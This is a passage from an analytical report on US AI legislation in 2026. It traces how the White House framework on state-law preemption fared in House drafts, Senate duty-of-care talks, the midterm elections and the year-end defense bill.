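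The draft is good evidence that some Democrats would negotiate over preemption. It is weaker evidence that the framework persuaded them, because people in Washington had long expected Obernolte and Trahan's proposal. Their terms also differed greatly from the President's. They accepted his main demand, but only for a limited period and a limited class of laws, and they asked for federal duties he had not offered.

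### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described its main requirements as audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. The bill had five original co-sponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Larger developers would have more duties than smaller ones, and the sponsors wanted national standards so that companies would not face different rules in each state.

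Taking the frontier rules out of a 269-page draft gave opponents fewer provisions to attack. One of the draft's other provisions would have renewed through fiscal 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had held up that renewal and could have held up the AI rules too.

Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One measure Saxena highlighted would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, a description that matches the FRONTIER Act. The day before Saxena's report, Trahan and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer had led a bipartisan group asking House leaders to act at once (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan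 Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

House leaders did make time for some of the framework's subjects. They brought the KIDS Act to a vote in June, and on 16 September the House passed a bill on data centers and electricity. The Associated Press reported that the bill would require state utility regulators to consider a standard under which utilities charge data centers the full cost of the new power they need.

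The House bill's use of "consider" is weak because state regulators could still decide to spread some of the cost among households. The bill therefore respects the states' authority but does not guarantee the household protection the White House had requested. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published as the Senate began its last week before the midterms, called a measure on AI's electricity costs "relatively toothless" and the only action Congress could plausibly take before the election.

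### The Senate negotiations

In the Senate, the most important talks involved Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune and Klobuchar had introduced an AI bill together in November 2023. It would have made companies assess the risks of AI systems used for important decisions and certify that the riskiest ones met federal standards. The Commerce Committee approved it in 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

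The new proposal went much further. The senators had not published a text, but Reuters described its terms on 11 September, citing Senate aides, a lobbyist in the talks and another person familiar with them. Stan summarized the report. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The law would also override state AI laws.

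The duty of care is more demanding than the House's requirement to publish a plan. Suppose a developer publishes a plan to spend two weeks testing whether its model will help someone make a biological weapon. It does the tests, finds nothing and releases the model. A week later, an outsider discovers an easy way around the safeguards. The company might have complied with the House draft if it followed its plan and reported the incident, but under a duty of care a court could ask whether two weeks of testing was reasonable.

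The blocking power would matter even if companies usually won in court. A lawsuit can take months, and by then a competitor may have released something better, so developers would have a strong reason to satisfy the government before release. This is close to the advance-permission system that the framework's free-market supporters most wanted to avoid. The power might not break the White House's rule against creating a new regulator, since Congress could give it to an existing agency such as the Commerce Department, which already employs AI safety researchers.

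The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz described a narrower aim of dealing with catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. He had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

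By then there was little time left before the election. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) called the window for action "essentially shut" in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. The same day, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, but that the process might not be quick. Two weeks later the talks had stopped. Cruz said he was frustrated and told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement." He said his committee could not take up a bill until the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

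The table compares the framework with both proposals. The Senate terms come from press reports, so a blank in the last column may only mean that nobody described that part of the talks.

| Framework, March 2026 | Great American AI Act, June | Senate proposal, September |
|---|---|---|
| States should not regulate AI development, with no end date | Narrowed: three years only | Kept in some form: would override state AI laws |
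| States should not "unduly burden" lawful uses of AI | Dropped: states keep their laws on use and deployment | Not reported |
| No safety duties for frontier developers | Added: published safety plans, with fines of up to $1 million a day | Added: a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks |
| National security agencies should understand frontier models and plan for their dangers | Expanded: companies explain their own risks to the public | Expanded: the government could block unsafe models |
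| No role for states in enforcing new federal rules | Added: state attorneys general enforce the frontier rules | Not reported |
| More research and training for workers | Kept as a subject: AI's effects on workers are a main concern | Not reported |
| Children, copyright, electricity and free speech | Mostly left to other bills | Not part of the reported terms |

Both groups kept some form of preemption and added rules for frontier developers. This supports Chilson's claim that the White House had identified a subject on which a deal was possible. It also suggests that a deal would require rules for frontier developers, the subject on which the White House had offered least.

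### Trump and Johnson in September

While the senators were negotiating, the President became less willing to make that concession. In September Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said that a strong president was the only guardrail needed. Johnson, who in March had declared that Congress must act, said AI companies could regulate themselves. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited the President's continued opposition to regulation as one reason consensus was elusive.

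Trump's remarks are easier to reconcile with the March framework than with what his administration did afterward. In March the White House asked for no safety duties on frontier developers, so a president who thought such duties unnecessary could have approved all of it. But in June he signed an order creating voluntary government reviews of new frontier models, which makes little sense if the dangers are a hoax. His negotiators also offered lawmakers a child safety bill with a duty of care in return for three years of preemption.

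The White House does not appear to have published any document after March that formally revised or withdrew its recommendations. The June order directed federal agencies and invited companies to cooperate, but it did not change what Trump was asking Congress to pass. The most important change, from permanent to three-year preemption, came in private negotiations that reporters described. Anyone who wanted to know the President's terms in the fall had to combine a March text, a June offer and his September remarks, and the three did not agree.

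This matters for the idea of a standing offer, which stays open until the other side accepts it or its maker withdraws it. A business term sheet often has an expiry date, and until then the recipient can assume the terms are still available. The White House gave no such date and didn't promise to keep its terms open. The offer remained open only in the sense that Congress could still pass a bill matching the March text, which Trump would very probably sign.

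But no Democrat with a known position wanted that bill. Gottheimer wanted binding federal standards, Trahan wanted audits and safety plans, and Klobuchar wanted government testing. Each was a counteroffer whose value depended on whether Trump would accept additions to his terms. After September, a Democrat who agreed to preemption risked angering voters and safety groups at home and then seeing the President reject the safety rules that were supposed to justify that concession.

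Republican negotiators had a similar problem. Thune could schedule a vote, but he could not assure Klobuchar that the President would sign the result. Trump's remarks against regulation made an agreement harder to reach in the few weeks when the senators were closest to one, although the remarks were not a veto threat and he had changed his mind about AI rules before. Johnson's remarks were arguably as damaging, because as Speaker he could keep a Senate bill off the House floor.

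### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and the new members take office in January. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cited an Associated Press count of at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that had changed hands. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) concluded that the result had upended Republican plans to preempt state AI laws.

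Klaassen, Klonick and Smith wrote that AI was rarely the headline issue in the election campaign, though technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the vote. They expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought the new Congress might create a federal standard. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) suspected that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act within the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption.

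He based his argument partly on seat counts. On the morning after the election, he thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill, whereas Republicans in 2026 had needed seven Democrats. He also thought lawmakers would be less afraid of the AI industry's political spending. Leading the Future, the super PAC whose advocacy arm had signed the March letter supporting the framework, lost in South Carolina in what he called the only competitive race it had entered.

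The forecast is weakest on whether the President would sign a bill. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, noted that Trump keeps his veto over federal legislation. Overriding it would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even on Hashim's highest numbers, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim recognized that any bill needed Trump's approval, but thought the defeat might lead him to replace his advisers and sign a bill he would once have refused. That is possible, but it is a guess about how Trump would react to losing, and his September remarks suggest the opposite.

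The election also reversed the two sides' positions in the negotiation. In March the White House wanted preemption and had to find something Democrats would accept in return. From January, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor, and they can offer Trump preemption in exchange for his signature on safety rules they want. Preemption could still become law, but with wording that Democrats choose.

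That wording would probably leave the states more power. House negotiators had already agreed to let states pass stricter child safety laws than the KIDS Act, and the Great American AI Act would not have overridden state laws on the use of AI. Republicans accepted both limits while they controlled the House, so Democrats have little reason to give the states less now.

On the same day, voters also passed more than 30 local ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Hashim. Goldman Sachs told investors to expect temporary bans that could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity. The framework would not have preempted most of the ballot measures, because it left zoning to states and localities. The White House had asked Congress both to speed up construction and to respect local zoning, and the vote showed how seriously those requests could conflict.

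### The year-end defense bill

Republicans' last chance to pass preemption in 2026 was to attach it to the annual defense policy bill, as House leaders had tried to do in 2025. In September 2026, some senators tried to add an AI-related antitrust exemption to the new bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). By mid-November, others hoped to add Hawley and Durbin's child safety bill.

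The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated 8 December, has nine divisions. Several have little to do with defense, including one on water projects and another called the Fix Our Forests Act. None of the titles mentions AI or state law. The last division is called "Other Matters", so the titles alone do not rule out a short provision on preemption. But a national AI law with its own safety rules would be out of place there, and the Senate talks that might have produced one had stalled in September.

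Even the defense bill still had to pass both chambers and receive the President's signature. None of the child safety and digital replica bills connected to the framework had passed both chambers, and any still unfinished when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Because the framework is not a bill and does not expire, Trump can send the same four pages to the new Congress.
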